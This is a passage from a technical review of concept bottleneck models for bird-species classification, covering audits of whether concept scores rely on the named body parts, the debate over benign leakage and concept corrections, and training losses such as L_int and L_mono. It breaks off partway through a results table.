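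Testing models on the per-image annotations does not show whether they detect concepts in each image or infer them from the species. A CBM trained on class-level labels matched these annotations 81.1% of the time, compared with 80.0% for a CBM trained on the per-image annotations themselves. For CEMs, the figures were 81.2% and 79.8%. A perfect species lookup would do better than all four models, because the class-level labels match the per-image annotations 82% of the time.

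### More species accuracy than the annotations support

To estimate how well the visible concepts predict the species, Saralajew and colleagues trained classifiers only on the concept values that workers gave each image. The best one, a small neural network, was right 37.5% of the time, while CBMs and CEMs often exceed 70%.

In this audit, 37% is the middle of a reference range, not an upper limit. The annotations are noisy, and a model that sees the photograph can use finer evidence than yes-or-no labels, such as a shade between two named colours. The amount of training data may also lower the figure, since the standard split has only about 24 training photographs per species. Better annotations, or more of them, might therefore support a higher accuracy, so accuracy above 37.5% is not enough alone to show that a model ignores its concepts.

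Saralajew and colleagues next tested whether a model's species predictions could be reconstructed from its concept scores. They trained a linear probe to predict the species from the scores alone and compared its accuracy with the model's.

| Concept labels in training | Model | Model's own accuracy | Probe on soft scores | Probe on rounded scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class-level | CEM | 76.9% | 69.7% | 69.5% |
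| Class-level | CBM | 72.6% | 69.0% | 68.5% |
| Per-image | CEM | 67.5% | 52.2% | 38.8% |
| Per-image | CBM | 58.2% | 57.2% | 52.1% |

With class-level labels, rounding the scores lowered the probe's accuracy by less than one percentage point. With per-image labels, it lowered accuracy by 13 points for the CEM and 5 for the CBM. Rounding therefore removes a good deal of species information only when the concept labels vary between photographs of a species.

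The CEM was 7 to 15 points more accurate than the probe on its soft scores. The missing information was in its concept vectors: another probe recovered 75.0% accuracy from them with class-level labels and 68.6% with per-image labels. This can't explain the CBM's gap of 3.6 points with class-level labels, because a standard CBM's label predictor receives only the scores. Saralajew and colleagues note that this predictor was trained together with the encoder, whereas the probe was fitted afterwards. A few points of the CEM's gap could likewise reflect a weakness of the probe.

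### Restricting the model to small patches

Even a model that predicts the species only from its concept scores may base those scores on the wrong evidence. Saralajew and colleagues identify four design choices that allow this:

- **Receptive field:** this is the area of the image that can affect a feature. In common networks, it covers most or all of the photograph, so a wing-colour score can depend on the head or the background.
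- **Shared features:** a standard CBM computes every concept from the same set of features, which can make several concepts rise together.
- **Length of the feature vector:** a standard score is ‖w‖ ‖g‖ cos θ, where g is the feature vector, w is the concept's weight vector and θ is the angle between them. A longer g scales every score at once, whether or not it points more closely in any concept's direction.
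- **Training on the task:** in joint training, the label loss pushes the scores towards whatever distinguishes the species.

They built a model that let them change most of these choices separately. At each position in the image, the model computes a feature vector for every concept and compares its direction with that of a learned concept vector. The concept's score is the highest similarity at any position. After training, a linear probe predicts the species from these scores alone.

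To limit the receptive field, they replaced ResNet50, a standard image network, with versions of BagNet, in which each feature depends on a square patch 33, 17 or 9 pixels wide from an image 224 pixels wide. All the models in the table learned from class-level labels and had separate features for each concept.

| Network | Training | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy of the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
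| ResNet50 | Concepts only | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | Concepts only | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| BagNet, 17-pixel patches | Concepts only | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| BagNet, 9-pixel patches | Concepts only | 76.2% | 15.9% |
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | Joint with the task | 70.6% | 55.0% |

Saralajew and colleagues conclude that most of the species information in the ResNet50 scores came from outside the local patch. With 33-pixel patches, the recoverable accuracy was close to the 37% that the workers' annotations support. They caution that changing the network may change more than the receptive field and that they did not test every combination of choices, so the results do not measure exactly how much each contributes.

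Because the concept labels are set by species, a completely correct set of concept values identifies the species. A model that gets more concepts wrong will therefore usually produce scores that contain less information about the species, even if none of those scores is based on the wrong evidence. The fall from 72% to 43% may partly reflect this poorer recognition of the concepts. The comparison with 37% is also less direct than it looks, because that figure comes from per-image annotations. When the 33-pixel model learned from those annotations, the probe reached only 25%.

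The effect of joint training is easier to interpret. With the same network and patch size, the probe's accuracy rose by 12 points while concept accuracy fell by 20. The extra species information therefore cannot come from better concept recognition and must come from the label loss.

Concept accuracy is weak evidence that a model has learned the concepts in these data. Koh and colleagues put the ratio of present to absent values at about one to nine on average, so a model that always predicted "absent" would be right about 90% of the time, close to the 33-pixel model's accuracy. The 33-pixel model's concept AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.93 for ResNet50, is better evidence that it had learned something about the concepts.

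Using shared features instead of separate ones lowered both concept accuracy and the probe's accuracy, so separate features were not a source of extra species information. Saralajew and colleagues studied vector length in a different experiment on a standard CBM. The lengths of g and w explained 99.7% of the variation in the model's scores. Fixing both lengths reduced species accuracy from 39.8% to 3.4%, but concept accuracy only from 82.8% to 81.6%. The lengths evidently carried species information that concept accuracy did not measure.

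### Where a concept score comes from

Researchers had suspected for some years that models did not predict bird concepts from the parts named in them. Margeloiu and colleagues used saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel contributes to an output. They examined photographs for which both a joint and an independent CBM had predicted the concept correctly. The "wing pattern" maps covered the whole bird, and the "leg colour" maps did not highlight the legs. The independent model did no better than the joint one, as one would expect if a model can learn the species from the concept labels alone.

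*Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) reports similar maps and found that models could predict a feature of a part without seeing that part. *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024) notes that these findings come from a dataset with class-level concepts. But saliency maps are only estimates, and Margeloiu and colleagues suggest that existing methods may be poorly suited to concept bottlenecks.

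Huang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models*, turned these observations into a score. They drew a box 90 pixels wide around the peak of each concept's saliency map and checked whether the named part lay inside it. Across eight image networks, it did for 12% to 26% of concepts in standard CBMs and 10% to 28% in hard CBMs. In one example that does not depend on the accuracy of a saliency map, a CBM gave "grey forehead" a probability of 86.4%, and removing the bird's head from the photograph reduced this only to 82.7%.

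Precise localisation remains difficult for more recent designs. *What Truly Grounds a Concept?* (2026) reports hit rates of 38.8% to 52.1% for three existing models on parts that cover less than 1% of the image. A model trained with the regions marked reached 83.8%.

Each score from the audit's 33-pixel model comes from one known patch, so the audit did not need saliency maps for this model. Saralajew and colleagues measured how often the centre of that patch was within about 34 pixels of the named part. They trained one version on class-level labels and another on per-image labels, and gave neither the part positions.

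| Part named by the concept | Class-level labels | Per-image labels |
|---|---|---|
| Head or bill | 80% | 59% |
| Body | 18% | 46% |
| Wing | 21% | 39% |
| Tail | 1% | 8% |
| Leg | 3% | 4% |

With class-level labels, the model mostly used the head to predict body, wing and tail concepts. The head is often the easiest way to tell species apart, and the species determines every other concept label. The 80% for head concepts is less impressive than it appears because a model that always used the head would also do well on them.

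Per-image labels weakened this shortcut but did not remove it. Saralajew and colleagues also took pairs of concepts that apply the same description to different parts, such as a white belly and a white throat, and checked whether the patch was closer to the right part than to the other. It was closer 51.9% of the time with class-level labels and 56.9% with per-image labels, compared with 50% by chance. Both tests cover only concepts that the model correctly predicted as present and whose part was visible, so they do not show where false alarms come from.

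### Hiding the named part

If a concept score depends on the part it names, hiding that part should change the score more than hiding another part. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024) define a concept's local region as the smallest set of input features that fully determines the concept. A model respects locality if changes outside this region don't affect its prediction of that concept. The researchers blacked out parts of the birds in CUB images and measured the average change in the concept scores, which range from 0 to 1.

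| Model | Change when the named part is hidden | Change when an unrelated part is hidden |
|---|---|---|
| CBM | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| Label-free CBM | 0.053 | 0.052 |
| CEM | 0.035 | 0.034 |
| ProbCBM | 0.008 | 0.007 |

Which part was hidden made almost no difference. A CBM still predicted the tail colour when the tail was hidden, and Raman and colleagues attribute this to the model inferring the colour from the body or head. Class-level labels encourage this because they give every photograph of a species the same tail colour, even when the tail is out of view, so training penalises the model for changing its answer on those photographs.

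Raman and colleagues suggest that CEMs and ProbCBMs may reduce locality problems because they can represent concepts in more detail. Saralajew and colleagues instead interpret the small changes as a sign that the scores are insensitive to the named part. The second interpretation fits the CUB results better, since a score that depended on the tail should change a lot when the tail is gone.

The audit repeated the test by blurring parts instead of blacking them out. In the 33-pixel model, whose scores range from −1 to 1, blurring the named part lowered the score by 0.437 on average, 0.355 more than blurring a random area did. In a CEM, whose scores range from 0 to 1, the average drop was 0.034, only 0.017 more than for a random area. Yet blurring the named part changed the CEM's species prediction in 19.4% of cases. Comparing the CEM's concept scores before and after blurring would have shown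 little reason for these changes.

Saralajew and colleagues warn against comparing the size of the drops across the two models, which differ in network, image preparation and score scale. The scale matters because a small drop in a probability close to 1 can correspond to a large drop in its logit.

The 33-pixel model reacted to local evidence, but for many concepts that evidence was on the head, so its larger response did not mean that it was using the right parts. Blurring the head lowered the scores of head concepts by 0.755, whereas blurring other parts lowered the scores of the concepts for those parts by only 0.135.

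Saralajew and colleagues did not test what happens when people correct the concepts. They checked only a condition for useful corrections, that a score should respond to the evidence a person would inspect. They limit their conclusions to CUB and its 112 concepts. They do not argue that models should give up all the accuracy that the annotations cannot explain, but they recommend finding out where it comes from before crediting it to the concepts.

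### Accurate predictors that ignore their own concept

A concept predictor can be accurate without using any evidence for its own concept if another concept predicts it, just as the classifier could recognise grey backgrounds by detecting hearts. Raman and colleagues give the example of "red fruit" and "circular fruit" in a dataset where cherries are the only fruit, so each concept predicts the other.

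They generalise this in a theorem. Suppose a model already knows some concepts perfectly and wants to predict another one, concept j. It has s rules of the form "if concept i has value r, then concept j has value q". Each rule is right with a probability of at least 1 − α when it applies, and each applies to at least a share β of the inputs. The model goes through the rules in order, uses the first one that applies, and guesses "absent" if none does. According to the theorem, some predictor that uses only the known concepts has an error of at most

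α + (1 − β)^s

With five rules that are each 95% reliable and apply half the time, the limit would be 0.05 + 0.03, or about 8%.

The theorem is false as stated, because its proof multiplies the probabilities that the rules fail to apply, as if the known concepts were independent. Suppose ten known concepts are always present or absent together, and are present half the time. Concept j is always present when they are, and is present half the time when they are absent. Each of the ten rules is perfectly reliable, so the formula gives an error of at most 0.1%. But when the known concepts are absent, they don't help predict concept j, so any predictor based on them has an error of at least 25% overall.

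The conclusion still holds for CUB, and showing this doesn't require a theorem. If the other concepts identify the species, they also determine the class-level value of the remaining concept. A model could then predict these labels for tail colour perfectly using only features of the head, wings and belly.

Models can fail to respect locality even when concepts are independent. Raman and colleagues also made images with a square or a triangle at each of several positions, where the shape at one position reveals nothing about the others. Their CBMs predicted every concept correctly, but the researchers could still shift a concept's score by at least 0.4 on average, and by more than 0.9 in the deepest models, by searching for the most disruptive changes outside its region. These changes can produce images unlike anything in the training data. The standard CBM did better when shapes were simply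 hidden. Its score changed by 0.500 when the relevant shape was hidden and by 0.052 when another was, although a CEM's score changed almost equally in both cases. The standard CBM could thus distinguish relevant from irrelevant regions when the concepts were independent, but not on the bird images.

### Birds with one feature changed

A more direct way to detect a species lookup is to show the model a familiar bird with one unfamiliar feature. For this purpose, Bader, Girrbach and colleagues (2025) generated *SUB*, a set of 38,400 realistic images covering 768 combinations of a CUB species and a feature it does not normally have. An image generator asked for a blue jay with a yellow crown tends to draw an ordinary blue jay. They therefore generated the blue jay alongside a second bird that could naturally have a yellow crown, and linked the two processes closely at the start so that the crown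 carried over to the blue jay. An image-and-text model then selected the best 50 of 500 images for each combination, and people checked samples.

A CBM given a generated image of a blue jay with a yellow crown predicted exactly the same concept values as for an ordinary blue jay, including the blue crown. Bader and colleagues found that none of the CBMs they tested could reliably detect the changed features, and they take this as strong evidence that the models infer concepts from the species. Generated images may confuse a model in other ways, but that would not explain why it predicted all of the original species' values.

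CBMs trained on per-image labels also failed, so class-level labels cannot be the only cause. Almost all the blue jays in the training data have blue crowns, so even when every photograph is labeled separately, a model that infers the crown's color from the rest of the bird will rarely be wrong.

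## Correcting concepts by hand and the dispute over benign leakage

A birdwatcher who notices that a model has labelled a bird's yellow crown as blue can correct the colour and see how the species prediction changes. If the prediction gets worse, the model was probably using the crown score for something other than the crown. Researchers disagree about how much this matters, and about whether a model with too few concepts needs leakage.

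### What a correction tests

In the earlier task, the label is 1 when at least one of two independent concepts is present. The first concept's score is 0.9 when that concept is present, 0.4 when only the second is present and 0.1 when neither is. A label predictor can ignore the second score, output 1 whenever the first is above 0.25, and always be right. If a user then replaces every score with its true value, the first score drops from 0.4 to 0 on the quarter of inputs where only the second concept is present, and the label prediction becomes wrong. Accuracy falls from 100% to 75%, even though every concept prediction was already right when rounded. The intervention score defined earlier relies on this effect.

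The inference is weaker when a user corrects only some of the concepts, because two concept errors can cancel out. Suppose the label is 1 when at least two of three concepts are present. If an input has only the first concept and a model predicts only the second, the predicted label is still right, because one concept is present either way. Correcting only the first concept then leaves two marked as present, which makes the label wrong even though nothing has leaked. The same thing happens when a model predicts brown for a red wing and the user marks red without unmarking brown. For this reason, Espinosa Zarlenga corrects all the bird concepts in a group, such as the possible colours of one part, at the same time.

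### Why corrections can succeed despite leakage

A label predictor might not use the leaked information. In the two-concept example, suppose both scores leak in the same way, but the predictor checks only whether either one is above 0.5. Corrections then do no harm, although each score has the highest possible CTL.

Leaked information can also remain after a correction. In a CEM, an intervention only chooses between two vectors computed from the image, so any other information in the chosen vector still reaches the label predictor. CEMs can therefore respond well to corrections even though Parisini and colleagues found that they leak at every setting.

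An experiment by Espinosa Zarlenga shows that a network can respond well to concept corrections without predicting the concepts well. The network was an ordinary bird classifier with no bottleneck and no concept loss. During training, an extra loss measured the species error after 22 units near the output were set to the true values of 22 concepts. The trained network became more accurate when a user corrected those units, but the units predicted their concepts with an average AUC of only 0.81, compared with 0.94 for an independently trained CBM. The label predictor had learned to respond to true values in those units, whether or not the network's own values for them were good concept predictions.

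The standard CUB annotations make it even easier for corrections to succeed, because they assign each species a fixed concept profile and each correction supplies part of it. Correcting enough concepts in effect gives the model the species label.

### The case against leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga sorts the objections to leakage into claims about interventions, interpretability and safety.

The claim about interventions is that overwriting a concept score also overwrites any other information the score contains, so a user cannot predict the result. In the cancer example from the start of the report, for instance, entering the correct tumour grade might make the prediction worse.

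According to the interpretability claim, a label predictor that uses leaked information no longer relies only on the named concepts, so a user cannot reconstruct from the concept scores how the model produced its answer.

The safety claim is about conditions that differ from those in training. Leaked information may be a shortcut, which is a feature, such as the background behind a bird, that predicts the label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. Leaked information may also stop predicting the label when the input images change.

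Espinosa Zarlenga accepts the safety concerns as legitimate but sets them aside, arguing that shortcuts are a problem for neural networks in general. The reply addresses the other two claims.

Some care is needed with the definitions in this reply. The formula for interconcept leakage has to be read with two different concepts, i and j:

I(Ĉᵢ;Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ;Cⱼ)

The published formula repeats one index, so taken literally it would require a score to contain more information about a concept than the concept itself does, which is impossible. The corrected version compares a predicted concept with the true value of another concept, whereas the ICL score compares two predicted concepts.

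### What a clean model gives up

When a concept set is incomplete, a label predictor that receives only clean concepts can never use the label information those concepts lack. Espinosa Zarlenga therefore replies that a useful model must let some of this information reach the predictor.

In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) compared models trained on full and reduced concept sets. The reduced sets contained a random quarter of the CUB concepts and a random tenth of those in AwA2, a dataset of photographs of 50 kinds of animal with 85 concepts.

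| Model | CUB, all concepts | CUB, a quarter | AwA2, all concepts | AwA2, a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jointly trained soft CBM | 71.0% | 56.5% | 87.5% | 76.3% |
| CEM | 76.7% | 74.4% | 91.1% | 90.1% |
| Network without concepts | 71.2% | 71.4% | 89.2% | 89.3% |

The CBM lost 11 to 15 percentage points, while the CEM, which can pass much more extra information, lost one or two. This CBM also has some leakage because it was trained jointly. Espinosa Zarlenga found that the performance of independently trained CBMs, which leak less, drops more when concepts are missing.

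The argument holds for log loss but not always for accuracy. If the concepts make one label 80% likely and the rest of the image moves this to 70% or 90%, the best guess stays the same. But with 200 bird species and few concepts, the missing information changes many guesses.

The obvious alternative is to add concepts, but annotating them is expensive. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that methods that use a language model to propose the concepts still tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks. Those methods also need concepts that people can put into words and a pretrained model that covers the field, which may not be available for a specialised medical task.

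### Sufficiency and localisation

Espinosa Zarlenga proposes that leakage is benign when a model keeps the extra information apart from the part of the representation that a user corrects. Each concept representation Ĉᵢ is split into a part C̄ᵢ that represents the concept and a residual Rᵢ that holds everything else. Benign leakage then requires two conditions, where R stands for all the residuals together and the subscript −i means "all concepts except i":

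- **Sufficiency:** I(Y;R|C) ≈ I(Y;X|C). The residuals contain all the label information in the input that the true concepts lack.
- **Localisation:** I(Y;C̄ᵢ|Rᵢ,Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y;Cᵢ|C₋ᵢ). The correctable part of each representation adds as much label information to the rest of the representation as the true concept adds to the other true concepts.

Suppose four species differ only in whether the wing is red and whether the beak is hooked, and all four combinations are equally common. Only wing colour is annotated. The species label has two bits of entropy, and the concept set lacks one of them. A model whose residual records beak shape supplies the missing bit, so it meets the sufficiency condition. Localisation also holds, because the wing score adds one bit to what the residual reveals, the same amount that the true wing colour provides.

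Localisation can fail in a model that has nothing wrong with it. In the two-out-of-three task with only two annotated concepts, a model with perfect concept scores and a residual equal to the third concept can predict every label correctly, and no correction can harm it. But the first concept adds 0.5 bits about the label when the second and third are known, compared with 0.31 bits when only the second is known. Espinosa Zarlenga describes benign leakage as a necessary condition for a model to be both accurate and responsive to corrections. This example would refute that claim if the definition required the two amounts to be exactly equal, but it requires them only to be "approximately equal" and does not specify how close they must be.

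Espinosa Zarlenga does not claim that the conditions are enough. How a model responds to corrections also depends on the label predictor, which may use a well-organised representation badly.

### Training on the corrected concepts

To encourage sufficiency, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a loss that measures the label error after every concept has been set to its true value:

L_int = average of Ly(f(g(x | C := c)), y)

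Here g(x | C := c) is the concept representation after the correction. The total training loss is the usual joint loss plus λ_int L_int. As the weight λ_int goes to infinity, a standard soft CBM approaches independent training, because f learns only from true concepts. The extra loss requires one more pass through the label predictor and slowed CEM training by about 10%.

The link to sufficiency can be derived by assuming that a correction changes only the concept part, so the label predictor receives the true concepts C and the residual R. If the predictor is flexible enough, the lowest average log loss it can reach is H(Y|C,R), which equals H(Y|C) − I(Y;R|C). Training cannot change H(Y|C), which depends only on the data, so it can lower this minimum only by putting more of the label information that C lacks into R.

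This proof assumes a form of localisation. To explain why training might produce localisation, Espinosa Zarlenga appeals to the tendency of neural networks to learn simple solutions first. If training repeatedly writes a concept's true value into one place, reading the concept from that place is simpler than encoding it again elsewhere. The main evidence is the classifier with 22 overwritten units, which came to predict their concepts moderately well without any concept loss. This supports the idea but is far from showing that all the concept information had moved into those units.

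L_int helped most in models whose extra information remains after a correction. On CUB with 22 concepts, a CEM trained without practice interventions and a CBM with a large side channel gained nothing from corrections until L_int was added, after which both became more accurate as more concepts were corrected. In jointly trained soft CBMs, however, the leaked information is in the scores that the user overwrites. On AwA2 with nine concepts, L_int made such a model more accurate than an independent CBM before any correction, but its accuracy fell once corrections began. The original objection about interventions therefore still applies to these models.

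### The test with 22 bird concepts

The most detailed evidence for benign leakage comes from a hybrid CBM, whose label predictor receives 22 concept scores and 500 unconstrained units. Espinosa Zarlenga trained it with L_int and compared it with an independent CBM that had only the 22 scores.

The hybrid identified 73.31% of species correctly and the independent model 47.61%. Their average concept AUCs were almost the same, at 0.937 and 0.939. The hybrid also gained more from corrections. After several corrections, it was more accurate than the independent model with all 22 concepts corrected, so it must have been using information outside the concept set.

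Espinosa Zarlenga tested whether the two models used the concepts in similar ways by comparing the weights in their linear label predictors. For each species, the comparison covered the five inputs with the largest weights in each model. On average, the two models shared 4.31 of the five. Two independent models trained from different random starting points shared 4.45, and a hybrid trained without L_int shared only 2.01 with the independent model. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that if the independent model counts as interpretable, the hybrid should too.

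This shows that L_int made the hybrid give its largest weights to much the same concepts, but not that those concepts account for most of the prediction, because many small weights can outweigh a few large ones. If each of the 500 free units varied independently with a standard deviation of 1 and had a weight of 0.1, their combined contribution would have a standard deviation of about 2.2. A concept score between 0 and 1 with a weight of 1 could change the total by at most 1. The 26-point difference in accuracy is a better guide to how much the free units matter.

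Espinosa Zarlenga also argues that a partial explanation is still useful, and that with an incomplete concept set even a clean model cannot fully explain its predictions. The second point confuses the prediction with the true label. An independent model with hard concepts computes its prediction from those concepts alone, so they explain the prediction completely, even when it is wrong. A user of the hybrid cannot be sure of this for any particular bird. However, the clean model is much less accurate, and whether a complete explanation is worth the lost accuracy depends on what the explanation is for.

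The disagreement is also partly about how to define leakage. Espinosa Zarlenga counts the free units as a shared part of every concept's representation, so any information in them is leakage. Parisini and colleagues' definition examines each predicted concept separately, so the 22 scores could be free of leakage even if the free units carried all the extra information. A critic can object to hidden information in a concept score and still accept a separate, openly declared side channel.

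### A correction that moves the error

Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, later tested the theory, with Espinosa Zarlenga as a co-author. They define the harm of correcting a set of concepts S as the change in average loss:

η(S) = (loss after correcting S) − (loss before any correction)

A positive value means the corrections made the predictions worse. They proved that this harm can be arbitrarily large even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency is arbitrarily close to exact.

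The proof uses an example in which C is an annotated concept and U is a missing one, each present half the time and independent of the other. The label is a number, Y = C + bU, with b greater than 1. The model's predicted concept Ĉ is wrong with probability p. Its residual stores Z = Ĉ XOR U rather than U itself. The label predictor recovers U as Ĉ XOR Z and then outputs Ĉ + bU.

Before a correction, the model always recovers U correctly. When it gets the concept wrong, its output is off by 1, so the mean squared error is p. A user then replaces Ĉ with C but leaves Z unchanged. Whenever the old concept was wrong, the label predictor now combines the right concept with a residual built for the wrong one and recovers the opposite of U. The output is then off by b, so the mean squared error becomes b²p. With p = 0.01 and b = 10, the correction raises the error from 0.01 to 1.

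Localisation does not detect this because it compares only amounts of information, regardless of what the information is about. The true concept provides one bit about the label. Once Z is known, the predicted concept also provides one bit, but that bit identifies U. Sufficiency fails only by the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p, which is 0.08 bits when p is 0.01 and approaches zero as p does.

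The theorem is less damaging than "arbitrarily large harm" suggests. The harm grows because b increases the scale of the label. The correction does not change how often the label is exactly right, since the model is wrong with probability p both before and after. L_int would also penalise the example model heavily, because its loss with the true concept is b²p, which a residual that stored U would reduce to zero. The theorem does show that the two conditions cannot guarantee a good response to corrections, as Espinosa Zarlenga had already warned.

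### Harm partway through a sequence of corrections

The more practical criticism is that L_int evaluates the model only after every concept has been corrected. A user facing 50 concepts will usually correct only a few, and L_int does not limit the loss at that point. If a residual has adapted to the model's usual concept errors, correcting some concepts creates a combination that the label predictor never saw in training. This can happen even with a complete concept set if a user corrects only one of two closely related concepts.

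Verghese and colleagues first studied this in synthetic data with five known concepts and two to 15 missing ones. They could check all 32 sets of corrections and all 120 orders. Without special losses, 84% of the orders passed through a harmful state. Harm was more frequent when the label depended more on the missing concepts, but the worst partial harm was no larger.

They propose a second loss, L_mono, which penalises any single correction that makes a prediction worse. Training picks a random set S of concepts that a user has already corrected and one further concept i, then computes:

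L_mono = average of max(0, loss after correcting S and i − loss after correcting S)

L_mono does not penalize a correction that helps or makes no difference. If no correction raised the average loss, no sequence of corrections could do harm at any stage. There are far too many combinations to check, so each training step samples five. L_mono can change the residual and the label predictor but not the predicted concepts, because the model could otherwise avoid the penalty by making its concept predictions worse.

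For the test on CUB, Verghese and colleagues drew 80 different sets of 50 concepts from the 312 original attributes and used the annotations of individual photographs. Each hybrid model had 50 concept scores and 32 free units, computed from the output of a pretrained image network. They trained three versions for each concept set and tried the same 512 random orders of correction on all of them. Without either training loss, correcting all 50 concepts raised the average log loss by 0.0198. With L_int, it lowered the average log loss by 0.0019. The table shows how the log loss changed before all 50 concepts were corrected.

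| Result on CUB | L_int | L_int and L_mono |
|---|---|---|
| Sequences that pass through a harmful state | 91.2% | 51.4% |
| Greatest harm at an intermediate stage | 0.0054 | 0.0004 |
| Species accuracy before corrections | 78.2% | 78.1% |
| Mean squared error of the concept scores | 0.156 | 0.146 |

The version without either loss was 77.9% accurate and had a concept error of 0.141, so L_int made the concept scores slightly worse and L_mono partly reversed this. Less complete concept sets led to more harm, both along the way and at the end.

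The 91.2% counts any rise in average loss above 0.00000001, so it includes even negligible increases. If each correction were equally likely to raise or lower the loss by a random amount, independently of the others, about 92% of sequences would exceed their starting loss at some point before the last correction. The harm was small. With natural logarithms, a rise of 0.0054 is equivalent to lowering the probability of the correct species from 0.700 to 0.696 on every photograph.

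The benefit of correcting everything was smaller still, equivalent to a rise from 0.700 to about 0.701. In these models, corrections hardly mattered in either direction. The free units probably gave the label predictor most of the information it needed. The annotations of individual photographs are also noisy and, unlike the class-level values, do not identify the species. The large gains in Espinosa Zarlenga's tests came from class-level values, so they may be a poor guide to the effect of corrections based on what a person sees in one photograph.

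L_mono has a related weakness, since it would be zero for a label predictor that ignored the concepts completely. Low harm is therefore reassuring only if corrections also clearly help. The experiment probably overstates harm in another way, because it corrected attributes one at a time in random order and so could mark a wing as both red and brown. Verghese and colleagues acknowledge that some intermediate states may be implausible, and that users who choose what to correct may do so in a different sequence.

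### Leaked information on shifted inputs

An expert's corrections would be especially valuable on unusual inputs, such as a noisy x-ray that a radiologist can still read but the model cannot. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that leakage does the most damage on such inputs, an effect they call leakage poisoning.

The models were trained on normal photographs and then tested on photographs with random black and white specks. The table shows results on CUB with all 112 concepts. A post-hoc CBM adds a bottleneck to an already trained network, and the residual version also adds a side channel.

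| Model | Normal, no corrections | Noisy, no corrections | Normal, all corrected | Noisy, all corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft CBM | 71.0% | 14.4% | 98.0% | 98.0% |
| Post-hoc CBM | 69.0% | 3.8% | 83.5% | 83.8% |
| Post-hoc CBM with residual | 71.8% | 4.3% | 88.1% | 50.3% |

Noise ruined all three models' predictions when no concepts were corrected. Correcting every concept brought the first two back to the accuracy they had on normal photographs, because the corrections replace every score in the bottleneck with fixed values, leaving nothing from the noisy image. In the residual model, the side channel still passes features of the noisy image to the label predictor, which was not trained on such features. The two post-hoc models differ mainly in the side channel, so comparing them shows its effect unusually clearly. It added about 5 points of accuracy on normal photographs and reduced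 accuracy by 33 points on noisy ones.

CEMs have the same problem because their vectors still depend on the image after a correction. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also found the problem with blurred, shrunken and distorted images. This is the best-supported argument against leakage, and the 2026 defence does not address it. L_int may increase the risk, since it rewards a model for relying on the residual after a correction. The tests of L_int and L_mono on CUB used ordinary photographs and did not examine this risk.

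Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues propose a standard for such cases. After a user corrects some concepts, the model, which also has the image, should be at least as accurate as the best possible classifier that knows only the corrected concepts.

Their own design, MixCEM, tries to meet this standard by reducing the leak when the input looks unfamiliar. Each "present" or "absent" vector is the sum of a fixed part, which is the same for every image, and a residual part computed from the image:

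vector = fixed part + (1 − H(p)) × residual part

H(p) is the entropy of the predicted concept in bits. At p = 0.99, the model keeps 92% of the residual, and at p = 0.5 it keeps none. This works to the extent that unfamiliar images make the model unsure of its concepts, as they did on average in the noise test. If an image made the model confidently wrong, the model would keep most of the residual. Training also drops residuals at random and includes a loss for predicting the label from the fixed parts and the true concepts alone. Unlike L_int, this loss trains the label predictor to work without any leaked information.

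On noisy images from AwA2 with a tenth of the concepts, MixCEM was up to about 48 percentage points more accurate than a CEM after corrections. It met the standard on most datasets but not on CIFAR-10, where an image-and-text model had supplied noisy concept labels. Correcting all the available AwA2 concepts did not fully restore its accuracy, which was 83.7% on noisy images and 98.0% on normal ones. Users cannot correct concepts missing from the annotations, so they cannot restore the model's information about those concepts when noise destroys it. Corrections also don't help when the image is too degraded for the expert to identify the concepts.

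## Methods that limit what a concept score can carry

L_int and L_mono train a model to respond well to corrections, but they don't prevent it from encoding information that the concepts lack. Other methods are meant to keep that information out of the concept scores, or at least out of the label prediction. Whitening did not do this in the digit experiment, and restricting a score to a small patch of the image does not ensure that the patch shows the right part of the bird.

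### Hard concepts and independent training

In 2021, Margeloiu and colleagues recommended the simplest remedy, which is to train the concept encoder and the label predictor independently and round the concept scores. The label loss never reaches the encoder, so training does not reward putting extra label information in the scores, and rounding discards most of what enters them by accident. Makonnen and colleagues point out that this lowers accuracy because the encoder and the label predictor cannot exchange information during training.

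How much accuracy a hard model loses depends on the label predictor and the concept set. In the earlier XOR example, a linear predictor can solve the problem from soft scores but not from zeros and ones. A more flexible predictor could solve it from zeros and ones, without any leakage. Missing concepts are harder to make up for, because a hard model with correct concepts does not receive the information that a soft model can leak.

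### Predicting hard concepts in sequence

In *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022) traced the lower accuracy of hard models to an incomplete concept set and to the standard encoder, which predicts each concept separately and so cannot represent which concepts occur together. For example, if an animal has either fur or scales with equal probability, but never both, separate predictions of 50% imply a 25% chance that it has both and a 25% chance that it has neither.

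Their autoregressive model predicts the concepts in a fixed order, and each prediction depends on the image and on the concepts already chosen:

p(c|x) = p(c₁|x) · p(c₂|x, c₁) · … · p(c_k|x, c₁, …, c_{k−1})

Once the model has drawn "fur", it can give "scales" a probability of zero. It draws 200 sets of hard concepts for each input and averages the resulting label predictions. This average still depends on the concept probabilities, but the label predictor learned from true concepts, so it could not learn a code hidden in those probabilities.

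Correcting a late concept should also change the earlier ones, which requires an extra step. Havasi and colleagues fix the corrected value in every sample, then weight each sample by the probability the model had given that value. If a user marks "scales" as present, samples that began with "fur" get a weight of zero, so the predicted probability of fur falls to zero.

They tested the design on CUB and on hospital records from 17,289 patients. For the records, the models used 22 concepts, such as "severe fever", to predict an early warning score from 0 to 15, which adds up points for abnormal vital signs. Both concept sets were complete. In the table, concept accuracy is the share of inputs for which a model got every concept right.

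| Model | Records, all concepts | Records, label | CUB, all concepts | CUB, label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, independent | 38.7% | 45.9% | 48.1% | 72.8% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.1 | 35.6% | 48.0% | 47.9% | 82.7% |
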